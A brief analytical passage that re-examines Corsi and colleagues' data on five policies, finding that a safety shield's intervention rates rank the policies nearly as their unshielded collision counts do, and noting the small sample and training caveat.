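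Corsi and colleagues' results allow a very small test of whether intervention rates predict collisions. Ranking their five policies by intervention rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by collisions without the shield, with a rank correlation of 0.8. With only five policies, an agreement at least this close would occur by chance about 7% of the time. These policies also trained without a shield, so the result may not apply to policies trained with one.
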